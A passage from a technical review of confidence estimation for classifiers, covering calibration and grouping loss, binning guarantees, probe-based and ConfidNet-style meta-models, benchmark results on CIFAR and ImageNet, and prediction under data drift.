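|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.711 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.948 |

Prediction A has one rival class, one point behind the top class, while prediction B has three rivals, each two points behind. At a temperature of 1, B's rivals together have slightly more probability than A's one rival, so B has the lower confidence. Lowering the temperature widens all the gaps, which reduces the probability of the more distant rivals much faster. Below T = 1/ln 3, or about 0.91, B has the higher confidence.

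Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, because it preserves the order of each photograph's logits. With only two classes, it also preserves the ranking of photographs by confidence, because confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits. With more classes, the new top probability depends on all the old ones, so the ranking can change, and AUROC can change with it even when the scaling is done correctly.

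### Calibration loss, grouping loss and noise

A predictor that also has the input x could aim for

q(x) = E[o | x],

the success rate among instances with that input. To see what the score alone loses, split the error of the raw confidence into three steps: s − o = (s − c) + (c − q) + (q − o). After squaring and averaging, the cross terms vanish, because q averages to c among instances with the same score and o averages to q among instances with the same input. What remains is

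E[(s − o)²] = E[(s − c)²] + E[(c − q)²] + E[q(1 − q)].

A confidence score's expected loss has three parts: the *calibration loss*, the *grouping loss* and the *irreducible noise*. Recalibration can remove the calibration loss but can't reduce the grouping loss, which comes from instances that share a score but have different chances of being classified correctly.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published an earlier version of this decomposition in 1973, for weather forecasts. His three terms are reliability (the calibration loss), uncertainty (the overall variance of the outcomes) and resolution (how much the success rate varies from score to score). Resolution lowers the Brier score, and the other two raise it. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended this to forecasts with more than two possible outcomes. Uncertainty minus resolution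 is the average of c(1 − c), which combines grouping loss and noise. Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, separated the two by introducing q.

Suppose a base model gives a confidence of 0.8 to every instance in two groups of equal size. It is right on 95% of one group and 65% of the other, so 0.8 is perfectly calibrated. A predictor that uses only the confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A predictor that also uses the group returns 0.95 or 0.65, and its expected Brier score is the average of 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.65 × 0.35, which is 0.1375. The difference, 0.0225, is the grouping loss, and it equals 0.15² because each group's rate is 0.15 away from 0.8. If the base model had given every instance a confidence of 0.9, there would also be a calibration loss of (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01.

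| Prediction | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Noise | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for everyone | 0.01 | 0.0225 | 0.1375 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 for everyone | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1375 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 or 0.65, by group | 0 | 0 | 0.1375 | 0.1375 |

Knowing the group improves ranking a lot, even though the drop from 0.16 to 0.1375 looks modest. These instances all have the same score, so the score alone gives an AUROC of 0.5. Adding the group raises AUROC to 0.73, and a system that accepts only the better group has a selective risk of 5% instead of 20%.

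How much of the loss counts as irreducible depends on what x contains. In the example, x is only the group. If x is the photograph itself, and each photograph has one correct label, then a fixed classifier is either right or wrong on it, so q is always 0 or 1. The noise is then zero, and the whole 0.16 is grouping loss. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado also describe the irreducible part as relative to what one can observe. A large grouping loss against the full input therefore doesn't mean that a practical predictor could do much better, because it can recover only the part that can be predicted from the features available to it.

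### Grouping loss in trained networks

Nobody can observe q directly, since each photograph gives only one outcome. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They sort the instances into 15 bins by confidence and divide the data in half. On one half, they fit a decision tree in each bin, using activations from the network's last hidden layer to split the instances into regions where the network's accuracy differs. On the other half, they measure the success rate in each region. The variance of these rates within a bin is the part of the bin's grouping loss that the tree captures.

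It is a lower bound because the regions can still be mixed. In the two-group example, a tree that separates the groups perfectly would give the full 0.0225. If each region were instead 80% one group and 20% the other, the regions' success rates would be 0.89 and 0.71, and the tree would give only 0.0081.

The raw variance needs two corrections. Measured rates differ by chance even when the true rates are equal. For example, two regions of 30 instances each, both with a true rate of 0.8, would show a grouping loss of about 0.0027 on average. Some of the variance also comes from the width of the bins, since instances in the same bin have slightly different scores. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate both amounts and subtract them.

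The experiments used image networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The test images were ordinary ImageNet photographs, photographs with artificial snow, and ImageNet-R, which depicts the same kinds of object in the form of paintings, toys, tattoos or origami. The experiments also used BART, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether a question belongs to a given topic, with five topics from its training data and five new ones.

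| Network and test data | Accuracy | Calibration loss | Grouping loss, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Large, ordinary photographs | 84.1% | 0.015 | 0.002 |
| ConvNeXt Large, artificial snow | 43.8% | 0.002 | 0.030 |
| ConvNeXt Large, ImageNet-R | 34.8% | 0.029 | 0.055 |
| BART, familiar topics | 88.2% | 0.026 | 0.000 |
| BART, new topics | 71.1% | 0.091 | 0.015 |

ConvNeXt Large had the highest grouping loss of all the networks on ImageNet-R. AlexNet, a much older and less accurate network, had the lowest, at 0.003. Isotonic regression reduced ConvNeXt Large's calibration loss on ImageNet-R to zero, but its estimated grouping loss stayed about the same, at 0.060. On ordinary photographs, no network had an estimate above 0.003.

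This favours one-score predictors on data like the training data, where even a tree with access to the last hidden layer found almost no useful information beyond the confidence score. A better method than a small tree might find more. On unfamiliar data the tree clearly found more, but it learned from labelled examples of that data, which a predictor trained before the data changed would not have.

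The grouping loss is an average, so a small value can also hide large errors for a few instances. If 5% of the instances with some score have a success rate 30 points below the rest, the grouping loss is only about 0.004. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B, a small open language model, for the birth dates of 5,000 people and measured confidence by the consistency of repeated answers. The scores were close to calibrated overall. Calibration was acceptable for American and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. A predictor that reads the question could correct for this, but a curve fitted to the score could not, because it gives the same estimate to every answer with the same score.

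### More access and its cost in labels

The same algebra shows that extra information can't hurt the best possible predictor. Suppose one set of features can be computed from another, as the top confidence can from the full list of class probabilities. If c is the success rate given the smaller set and d the success rate given the larger one, then

E[c(1 − c)] = E[d(1 − d)] + E[(c − d)²].

The left side is the best Brier score from the smaller set, and it is never lower than the best score from the larger one. This is a case of the data-processing principle, which goes back to David Blackwell's 1953 work on comparing experiments. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) applies it to language models that answer yes or no. The final hidden state determines the margin between the logits for "yes" and "no", and the margin determines the answer. The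 best possible prediction from the margin is therefore no better than the best from the hidden state, and the best from the answer is no better than the best from the margin.

A fixed image classifier computes all its activations from the photograph, so they give no additional information to a predictor that already has the photograph. They can still help in practice, because a linear probe may extract from a hidden layer what would take a large network and many labels to learn from pixels. Villuri and colleagues measure information by what a linear predictor can extract, and in their tests a probe ranked answers somewhat better than the output margin did.

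The principle applies to the best possible predictor, not to one fitted to a few hundred labels. In the earlier example of two groups that share a score of 0.8, a predictor might have ten yes-or-no features, of which one identifies the group and the other nine are irrelevant. A table with a cell for every combination of features has 1,024 cells. With N labels, noise adds an average of about 0.1375/N per cell to the expected Brier score, or about 141/N for the whole table. Knowing the group lowers the expected Brier score by only 0.0225, so the table needs more than about 6,000 labels to beat a predictor that ignores all ten features.

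A linear regression on the same ten features fits only 11 numbers, each of which adds about as much estimation error as one cell. With around 60 labels, this error cancels the gain from using the features, and with 1,000 labels the regression keeps over 90% of the gain. The error grows with the number of quantities to fit, which depends on the model as well as on the access. The whitebox logistic regression of Chen, Navrátil and colleagues has 170 inputs and its blackbox counterpart has ten, so the probes have to add more information to make up for the extra error. A developer can limit the risk by fitting both versions and keeping the one that does better on held-out labels.

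### Guarantees for bins

Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, prove how accurate a table is when every bin holds the same number of labelled instances. With N labels, M bins and an accepted risk of failure α, the probability is at least 1 − α that every stored rate is within

ε = √( ln(2M/α) / (2(⌊N/M⌋ − 1)) )

of the true success rate in its bin, where ⌊N/M⌋ is N/M rounded down. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, by which the mean of n independent outcomes is off by more than ε with a probability of at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Adding up this probability over M bins and setting the total equal to α gives ε.

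The "− 1" accounts for an instance that marks the edge of a bin. Gupta and Ramdas show that one can use the same data to place the edges and measure the rates without breaking the independence that Hoeffding's inequality needs, as long as the averages exclude the instances on the edges.

With 1,000 labels, five bins and α = 0.1, ε is 0.108. This is nearly four times the standard error for a bin with 200 labels and a success rate of 0.8, because the guarantee covers all bins at once and makes no assumption about how success depends on the score. Reducing ε to 0.05 with ten bins takes about 10,600 labels.

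In practice, tables tend to need fewer labels than the theory requires. On a data set of credit card defaults, Gupta and Ramdas found that 500 labels were enough for a ten-bin table to be within 0.1 of the true rate for 90% of instances, while their theory requires 1,500. A version that used half the labels to place the bin edges and the other half to measure the rate in each bin needed 1,000.

Taskazan and colleagues use bins of equal width, which can leave some bins nearly empty. A theorem in Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, covers bins with edges chosen in advance. If a bin has n labels and its outcomes have variance v, its stored rate is within

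√( 2v·ln(3M/α)/n ) + 3·ln(3M/α)/n

of the true one, for all bins at once, again with probability at least 1 − α. In a five-bin table with α = 0.1, a top bin with 500 labels and a success rate of 0.9 gets a margin of 0.07. A bottom bin with 20 labels and a success rate of 0.25 gets a margin of 1.06, which guarantees nothing, since a success rate is always between 0 and 1.

Gupta and colleagues also prove that Platt scaling, or any other method that maps different scores to different probabilities, can't have a guarantee of this kind. When scores are continuous, hardly any two instances share a score, so no amount of data can rule out that the success rate jumps up and down between neighbouring scores. A table avoids this problem because its guarantee is weaker and covers only the average success rate in each bin. With a single bin, about 150 labels are enough to estimate the overall success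 rate to within 0.1 with 90% probability.

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) compares how many labels different methods need to reduce the calibration error to ε. A table with M bins needs a number proportional to M/ε². A Platt curve needs a number proportional to 1/ε², provided that some curve of that shape fits well enough. The paper's own method combines the two by fitting a curve, dividing its outputs into bins with equal numbers of instances, and returning the average output in each bin instead of the average outcome. Curve outputs within a bin vary much less than outcomes of 0 and 1, so their average is less noisy, and the number of labels needed grows roughly as M + 1/ε². With 100 bins, the method's calibration error was 35% lower than an ordinary table's on CIFAR-10 and about a fifth of the table's on ImageNet.

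### The assumption that drift breaks

All these guarantees assume that the labelled instances and the new ones are independent draws from the same distribution. Drift violates the same-distribution assumption. Even *covariate shift*, where the mix of inputs changes but the success rate for each input stays the same, can make a table wrong.

Suppose the harder of the two groups grows from half of the instances with a score of 0.8 to 80% of them. The success rate at that score falls to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.71, but the table still returns 0.8. A predictor that takes the group as an input needs no correction, because the success rates within the groups are still 0.95 and 0.65. The table's error comes entirely from grouping loss. If all instances with the same score had the same chance of success, changing the mix could not affect c(s).

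Gupta and colleagues show how to correct the table. They weight each labelled outcome by the ratio of its input's frequency in the new data to its frequency in the old. Here the weights are 0.4 for the easier group and 1.6 for the harder one, which give the correct success rate of 0.71. A developer can often estimate such weights from unlabelled data, but needs the raw inputs. Weighting also weakens the guarantee, because the margin grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest weights. In this example the ratio is 4, so the margin is 16 times as wide.

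Weights don't help if the success rate for a given input changes, for example because the same photograph now has a different correct label. Detecting such a change requires new labels.

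## Experiments on held-out data: simple against complex, outputs against internals

Taskazan and colleagues tried more complex "parametric" meta-models, each with a separate calibration step, before settling on a table of bins. They report that the table did equally well and that isotonic regression gave no significant difference in Brier score. But they give no numbers for these comparisons and do not name the complex meta-models or list their inputs.

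The result is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Two of the three data sets, on credit card customers and a bank's marketing calls, have only two classes, so the gap and the entropy would have given a complex meta-model no information beyond the confidence score. The third, Fashion-MNIST, has small pictures of clothes in ten classes. The tie with isotonic regression also fits the theory that, with calibrated scores and 1,000 labels, a perfect curve could improve on a ten-bin table's Brier score by at most about 0.005. The labelled test sets had between 553 and 1,403 instances. The result isn't evidence about internals, because the predictor used only outputs.

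### Different curves for the same score

Johansson and colleagues compared a rigid curve with a flexible one and published the numbers. They used 20 public data sets with 3 to 11 classes and 150 to 5,000 instances, trained three kinds of base model on each, and estimated the probability that the predicted label was right. One estimate came from Platt curves, with a separate curve for each label. The other came from *Venn-Abers*, a method that uses isotonic regression. It adds the new instance to the calibration data twice, once as if the predicted label were wrong and once as if it were right, and fits an isotonic regression each time. This gives two probabilities, p₀ and p₁, which Johansson and colleagues merge into

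p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁).

For example, 0.7 and 0.8 become 0.73. The averages over the 20 data sets were as follows.

| Base model | Calibration error: none, Platt, Venn-Abers | AUROC: none, Platt, Venn-Abers |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.140, 0.031, 0.027 | 0.729, 0.711, 0.713 |
| Random forest | 0.071, 0.027, 0.030 | 0.822, 0.783, 0.805 |
| Boosted trees | 0.084, 0.038, 0.038 | 0.810, 0.760, 0.798 |

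Both methods removed more than half of the calibration error. The flexible step function did almost no better than a curve with two fitted numbers per label.

Calibration used a third of the training data, while the uncalibrated models trained on all of it, and accuracy fell by one to two percentage points. Ranking, measured by AUROC, also got worse, especially with Platt scaling. On a set of 178 wines, the random forest's AUROC dropped from 0.96 to 0.58 with Platt scaling and to 0.91 with Venn-Abers. Those figures depend on roughly four errors, because the forest was right about 98% of the time.

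Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tested five calibrators on 21 kinds of classifier, using two-class tabular data. They calibrated the probability of the positive class rather than the probability of a correct answer, but the Brier score is the same for both. If p is the predicted probability of the positive class, and y is 1 for a positive instance and 0 for a negative one, the squared error is (p − y)². When the classifier answers "negative", its confidence is 1 − p and its correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) is 1 − y, so the squared error is still (p − y)².

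Venn-Abers lowered the Brier score by 4.1% on average, beta calibration by 3.9% and isotonic regression by 3.7%. Beta calibration fits a three-parameter curve that can leave its input unchanged. Results varied widely, and even beta calibration improved the score in only 57.5% of cases. Isotonic regression slightly worsened the logarithmic loss, probably because it can return probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 and this loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does.

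Some of the strongest classifiers, such as CatBoost (a boosted-trees package), usually did worse after calibration. As in the experiments of Johansson and colleagues, part of the loss may come from the smaller training set rather than the calibrator. A developer who already has a separate labelled test set would not need to shrink the training set to calibrate.

### More information from the outputs

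A calibrator that maps one score to a probability can't help much if that score ranks answers badly. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) looked for better scores in the classifier's outputs. They tested 84 classifiers trained on ImageNet. Some were very accurate, but their confidence scores ranked their answers poorly. For one of these, EfficientNet-V2-XL, no threshold on the top confidence reduced the error rate among accepted answers to 2%.

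One possible cause is that a network gives too much probability to classes that have almost no chance of being right. Suppose the top logit for photograph A is 5 points ahead of all 999 others, while the top logit for photograph B is only 1 point ahead of the runner-up but 12 points ahead of the other 998. The softmax gives A a confidence of 0.13, because the 999 small probabilities add up, and gives B a confidence of 0.73, even though only B has a serious rival to its top class. Ranking the photographs by the gap between their top two logits puts A first.

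Cattelan and Silva's preferred score subtracts the mean logit μ from every logit, divides by a measure of their overall size, and takes the largest result:

(z₁ − μ) / (Σ |zₖ − μ|^p)^(1/p).

The only parameter to fit is p, and fewer than 500 labelled images were enough to choose it. When p is large, the biggest logits dominate the sum. The method also works from class probabilities alone, because their logarithms differ from the logits only by a constant, which cancels when the mean is subtracted. So it is a blackbox method by Chen and colleagues' definition.

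The table compares scores by a normalised AURC, which is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. VGG16 is an older, less accurate network.

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Top confidence | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Top confidence, temperature fitted for calibration | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| Top confidence, temperature fitted for AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Gap between the top two logits | 0.194 | 0.205 |
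| Largest normalised logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

For EfficientNet-V2-XL, the gap between the top two logits gave about 90% of the best improvement without any fitting. The improvement came from using other outputs, not from a more flexible model. For VGG16, the same gap was worse than the top confidence, and nothing gave a noticeable improvement. The new scores helped only 58 of the 84 classifiers, so a developer has to compare the candidates on held-out labels and keep the top confidence if it predicts correctness best.

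The base model's answers to slightly altered inputs may also help predict whether its original answer is correct. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, made six mild changes to each image, such as a small rotation, blur or JPEG compression. They scored each prediction by how often the label stayed the same and how little the confidence changed. On clean data, this consistency score detected errors less well than the top confidence did in every family of models they tested. For frozen convolutional image networks, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it needed 8 to 15 times the computation.

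Confidence and consistency (whether the label stays the same when the image is changed) overlap because of a proven limit. A change to the image can flip the label only if the gap between the top two logits is at most √2 times the distance the logits move. With a gap of 4, for example, they have to move by at least 2.83. A flip can therefore add information about correctness beyond the gap only if the logits move further for wrong answers than for right ones with the same gap. Among predictions with about the same gap, the distance moved predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely above chance. Consistency added information, however, when noise or a deliberate attack had distorted the confidence.

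### The probe experiments of Chen and colleagues

Chen and colleagues tested whether a network's internal layers help predict if its answers are correct, compared with using its outputs alone. They used a residual network on CIFAR-10 and trained the probes and meta-model on 10,000 held-out images. They ran everything twice, first with the original labels and then with wrong labels on a random 30% of images. They describe this noise only in the meta-model's training and tuning images, but the base model's training labels were presumably noisy too, because they call that model noisy and its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 77.4%. The test labels stayed clean.

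Another experiment used a mixed pool of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images. The two sets have no classes in common, so every answer the base model gives to a CIFAR-100 image is wrong. The table gives the AUROC for each method.

| Method | Clean labels | Noisy labels | Clean labels, mixed pool | Noisy labels, mixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (top confidence) | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
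| Blackbox, logistic regression | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Blackbox, boosted trees | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Probes, logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Probes, boosted trees | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

With clean labels, neither the full list of class probabilities nor the probes improved on the top confidence. The logistic regression on 170 probe outputs performed worse than the one on ten class probabilities. Chen and colleagues tried a penalty that sets many weights to zero, but found no satisfactory explanation for the worse performance.

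With noisy labels, adding the probes helped much more than using a more complex meta-model. On the CIFAR-10 test images, the probes raised AUROC by 0.08 with either type of meta-model, while replacing logistic regression with boosted trees raised it by only 0.01 with either set of inputs. More flexible probes, with a hidden layer of 100 units, classified images better at many of the earlier layers, but the meta-model's performance stayed about the same.

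In the pool that mixed CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, the probes accepted fewer of the CIFAR-100 images than the softmax score did. Chen and colleagues set each threshold to accept 70% of the base model's correct answers in the noisy condition. On CIFAR-10 images alone, 95% of the answers the boosted-tree probe model accepted were right, compared with 87% for the softmax score. In the mixed pool, the figures were 71% and 54%. If the pool contained all 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images, the softmax score accepted about 3,800 of them and the probe model about 1,900.

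To find out where the gain came from, Chen and colleagues measured how much the boosted trees relied on each input. With clean labels, the most important inputs included the last layer's probabilities for the chosen class and the runner-up, which are also available to a blackbox predictor. With noisy labels, the trees made almost no use of the last layer and relied mainly on the second-to-last, and to a lesser extent on layers 12 to 15. Chen and colleagues suggest that the last layer is the most directly exposed to the wrong labels, while earlier layers keep more reliable features.

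Another possible explanation is the probes' extra training data. They had access to the layers, but they also learned to classify images from 10,000 examples that the base model had never seen. Chen and colleagues could have tested this by giving the blackbox meta-model the outputs of a separate classifier trained on the same 10,000 images, but they did not. The experiment also covers only one network and one kind of label noise, and the published AUROCs have no error bars.

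### Later tests of internal features

Shen, Bu and colleagues (2023) reran the probe method on clean data, as a baseline for their own predictor in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning Using a Dirichlet Meta-Model*, and got worse results. Its AUROC was 0.902 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.921 for the top confidence, and 0.803 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.868. The gap may be larger on CIFAR-100 because each probe returns 100 probabilities there instead of ten, which gives the meta-model many more inputs to fit. The method did do well at recognising unfamiliar images. With a base model trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers was 0.969, compared with 0.863 for the top confidence.

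Shen and colleagues' own meta-model takes input from up to four internal layers and outputs a *Dirichlet distribution*, a probability distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. A narrow distribution indicates little uncertainty about the class probabilities, even if they favour no single class. The meta-model's top class probability had an AUROC of 0.922 on CIFAR-10, about the same as the base model's, and 0.858 on CIFAR-100, slightly below the base model's. The two models' scores are not fully comparable, because the meta-model also predicts the class, and Shen and colleagues tested whether it could detect its own errors rather than the base model's.

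*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) presents *ConfidNet*, a five-layer network that takes the base model's second-to-last layer as input. It is trained to estimate the probability the base model gave to the true class, rather than whether the answer is correct. If the base model calls a deer a horse, the correctness label is 0 whether the model gave "deer" a probability of 0.3 or 0.01. ConfidNet's target is that probability, so it distinguishes a near miss from a gross error. The answer must be right if the true class gets a probability above 1/2, and wrong if it gets less than 1/K, where K is the number of classes.

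ConfidNet's AUROC was higher than the top confidence's in all six settings, but by less than 0.01 each time. It gained more in the area under the precision-recall curve for errors, which rose from 0.454 to 0.499 on CIFAR-10. Training it to predict whether each answer was correct (1 or 0), instead of the true class's probability, gave only 0.480. Corbière and colleagues point out that Blatz and colleagues had already used a similar outcome-based method for machine translation in 2004. ConfidNet's output estimates the probability of the true class rather than the probability that the answer is correct, so it needs calibration before a user can read it as a success rate.

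Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on the base model's own training images, where the base model usually makes too few errors to train a meta-model. ConfidNet's graded target helps because it varies even among correct answers. Training on a held-out 10% of the data gave worse results on most data sets, because the base model made no more errors on that smaller set than on the full training set. The exception was CIFAR-100, where held-out data gave a very slight improvement. The base model was right on 96% of its training images there but only 66% of the held-out ones.

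The later *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) tested deeper confidence networks and found that they did not help. Corbière and colleagues did get a further small gain by changing the features, letting a copy of the base model's earlier layers adapt to predicting errors. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (2025) reports a similar pattern for language models, where replacing logistic regression with a small neural network rarely changed the results but adding new features of the input did.

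ConfidNet's advantage was not consistent across a wider range of data. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared it with softmax scores and several other methods on six image collections and various shifted versions of them. No method consistently beat the softmax baselines. ConfidNet did worse than the softmax score on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, with an AURC of 0.143 against 0.062. It did better on CAMELYON, a collection of tissue images, with 0.005 against 0.010.

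*A Canary in the Neural Mine* is a more recent and larger benchmark, covering 19 existing methods and several networks trained on ImageNet. On their own, scores from internal features ranked answers worse than the top confidence did. On distorted and unusual images, the best such score had an average AUROC about 0.02 to 0.03 below that of the top confidence. The benchmark then tested what these scores add when combined with the top confidence.

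Much of what internal scores measure was redundant with the top confidence. For example, an internal score can compare an image with all training images or only with those of the predicted class. Using only the predicted class raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when the score was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with the top confidence.

The paper's own method, CANARY, tries to keep only the new part. It removes the 512 directions in which the second-to-last layer's activations vary most, since these mainly separate the classes. In what remains, it measures the distance from the new image to its 100th nearest neighbour among correctly classified training images of the predicted class. It then converts the distance and the top confidence into percentiles, r and m, with higher values for more trustworthy answers, and adds their logarithms:

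score = w·ln m + (1 − w)·ln r.

The weight w is the only number fitted to outcomes, and it gives the top confidence between 70% and 95% of the total weight. With so little to fit, the combined score was almost never worse than the top confidence alone. Its AUROC was at least as high in 379 of 385 pairings of a network with shifted test data, and the largest drop was 0.0002.

The gains were small, but they were larger where the top confidence ranked answers less well. For example, two versions of the same network differed only in their fine-tuning. For the version whose top confidence had an AUROC of 0.878 on ordinary images, the average gain on shifted images was 0.0008. For the other, with an AUROC of 0.865, it was 0.0042.

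| Predictor that reads internals | Test data | AUROC, top confidence | AUROC, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted probes, Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Probes, rerun by Shen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.921 | 0.902 |
| Probes, rerun by Shen and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 0.868 | 0.803 |
| ConfidNet, Corbière and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.915 | 0.921 |
| ConfidNet, Corbière and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.863 |
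| CANARY with ViT-B/16 | shifted ImageNet | 0.854 | 0.855 |
| CANARY with EfficientNet-B4 | shifted ImageNet | 0.832 | 0.841 |

All these base models were trained on ordinary, mostly clean labels, and no predictor gained as much as 0.01. The exception is the gain of 0.08 with noisy labels, a condition that none of these later studies repeated.

Larger gains sometimes come from a faulty baseline. Jaeger and colleagues found that computers often round a very high softmax probability to exactly 1, which creates ties among the most confident answers. With the usual 32-bit numbers, this happened to 82% of one network's answers on CIFAR-10. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC of the top confidence from 0.859 to 0.949. A predictor that reads the logits or activations could therefore appear to gain 0.09 in AUROC just by avoiding the ties.

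*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, 2026) reports an even larger gain on CIFAR-10, with an average AUROC of 0.79 against 0.505 for the top confidence. This is not good evidence for using internal activations, however. Chen, Shen, Corbière, Jaeger and their colleagues all found an AUROC of at least 0.91 for the top confidence on clean CIFAR-10 data, so a baseline close to chance suggests a problem with the test. The new method's AUROC was also unstable, at 0.909, 0.500 and 0.962 in three training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

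### The objection that the base model should be repaired

If a meta-model can detect errors, it must have information that the base model did not use properly, so a developer might do better to repair the base model than to build a second model around it. This objection is strongest for Chen and colleagues' noisy condition, where earlier layers seem to hold useful information that the final answer lacks. The developer could use the 10,000 images that trained the probes to retrain the last layer instead. Correcting the labels would be better still, since the network trained on clean labels had higher accuracy and a higher AUROC, even without probes.

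Detecting a likely error is easier than correcting it. Suppose a predictor finds a group of photographs that the base model labels "cat" with 60% accuracy, compared with 95% for its other answers. The group is worth sending to a person for review. But if 30% of the photographs are dogs and 10% are other animals, "cat" is still the best answer for every photograph in the group, so the predictor doesn't provide a better label.

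With two classes, if the true probability of a correct answer is below 0.5, the other class is more likely to be right, and switching to it raises accuracy. For example, if 10% of instances have a success rate of 0.3, switching those answers raises overall accuracy by four percentage points. If every probability is above 0.5, the predictor can still rank answers by risk, but it can't improve any of them. A developer can check whether switching would help by looking for groups of held-out instances with a success rate below 0.5.

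Repairing the classifier, when possible, may well be better than adding a separate error detector. Jaeger and colleagues compared ConfidNet with *Monte Carlo dropout*, which runs the network many times with random parts switched off and averages the outputs. ConfidNet ranked answers better on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, as measured by AUROC. But the averaging in Monte Carlo dropout made the classifier more accurate, so it had the better (lower) AURC on both data sets, 0.067 against 0.073 on CIFAR-100.

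Cattelan and Silva's results also support repairing both the confidence score and the classifier. Changing one number in the confidence formula removed the worst ranking failures. After that, the more accurate classifiers almost always had the lower AURC, so accuracy should be the main criterion when there is a choice of classifiers. Shen and colleagues tried a smaller repair. They retrained only the last layer and stopped when its uncertainty scores, rather than its accuracy, were best. This raised AUROC from 0.863 to 0.929 for telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. That is a large part of the gain from the probe method, but their Dirichlet meta-model still did better, with an almost perfect AUROC.

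The person who needs the predictor often can't fix the base model, as when a customer uses it over the internet. Even the owner may not want to retrain it. Taskazan and colleagues mention the expense, and Shen and colleagues add that developers may put accuracy first or have to meet other requirements, such as fairness or privacy, that conflict with better uncertainty estimates. A meta-model doesn't change the base model's answers, so adding one can't reduce the base model's accuracy.

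A repaired base model still makes mistakes, so a user still needs to know which answers to trust. The developer has to record new outcomes and refit the predictor, because the old outcomes include mistakes the base model no longer makes.

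## Experiments with simulated drift

A predictor can also go out of date when the base model stays the same but its inputs change. If only the mix of scores changes, averaging over the bins corrects for it, as in the earlier worked example. But if answers with the same score are now right less often, a table built from old labels is wrong.

Without labels, nobody can tell which kind of change has happened, because different kinds can produce the same unlabelled data. Suppose a classifier labels a patient "ill" whenever a test is positive. In the old data, half the patients are ill, and the test is positive for 80% of the ill and 40% of the healthy, so the classifier is right 70% of the time. At a new clinic, 72% of tests are positive instead of 60%. If each test result is as reliable as before, accuracy is 69%, the same figure a table of old success rates would give. If instead the illness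 is more common there and the test responds to ill and healthy people as it did before, 80% of the new patients are ill and accuracy is 76%.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. If a developer knows everything about the old labelled data and the new inputs, but two ways of labelling the new inputs are still possible, there is always some classifier that is more accurate under one labelling than the other, and no method can work out its accuracy. An estimate therefore needs an assumption about the shift. Covariate shift is one such assumption, as long as the old data cover every kind of new input. Another is *label shift*, in which the mix of classes changes but each class looks the same as before. A method that is right under covariate shift is generally wrong under label shift,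 as in the clinic example. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) proves that estimation is also possible when the class mix and a few features shift together.

### Keeping a test set up to date

Taskazan and colleagues tested how many new labels a developer needs to keep an accuracy estimate current. They divided each data set in two by a condition. For Fashion-MNIST the condition was the class, for credit card customers it was the repayment status, and for the bank's marketing calls it was either an employment figure or whether the bank had called a mobile phone. They drew k% of the training and test instances from one side and k% of the "production" instances from the other, using eight values of k from 10 to 90, excluding 50. At k = 10, for example, mobile calls could make up 10% of the test set and 90% of the production data.

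They then labelled production instances in 40 small batches, until there were as many new labels as old ones. In two of the four labelling strategies they kept all the old labels, and in the other two they dropped an old label for each new one. Within each pair, they chose instances at random for one strategy and used the standard deviation in each bin for the other. They ran 128 experiments, one for each combination of four splits, eight proportions and four strategies, and repeated each until it had been run four times.

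In each experiment, they compared the accuracy on the current test set with the average prediction from a table of bins. They also tried both after *resampling*, which copies test instances of the kinds that are more common in production. To do this, they grouped all instances into clusters by their features and class probabilities, and gave each test instance the weight

w = (T/P) / (t/p),

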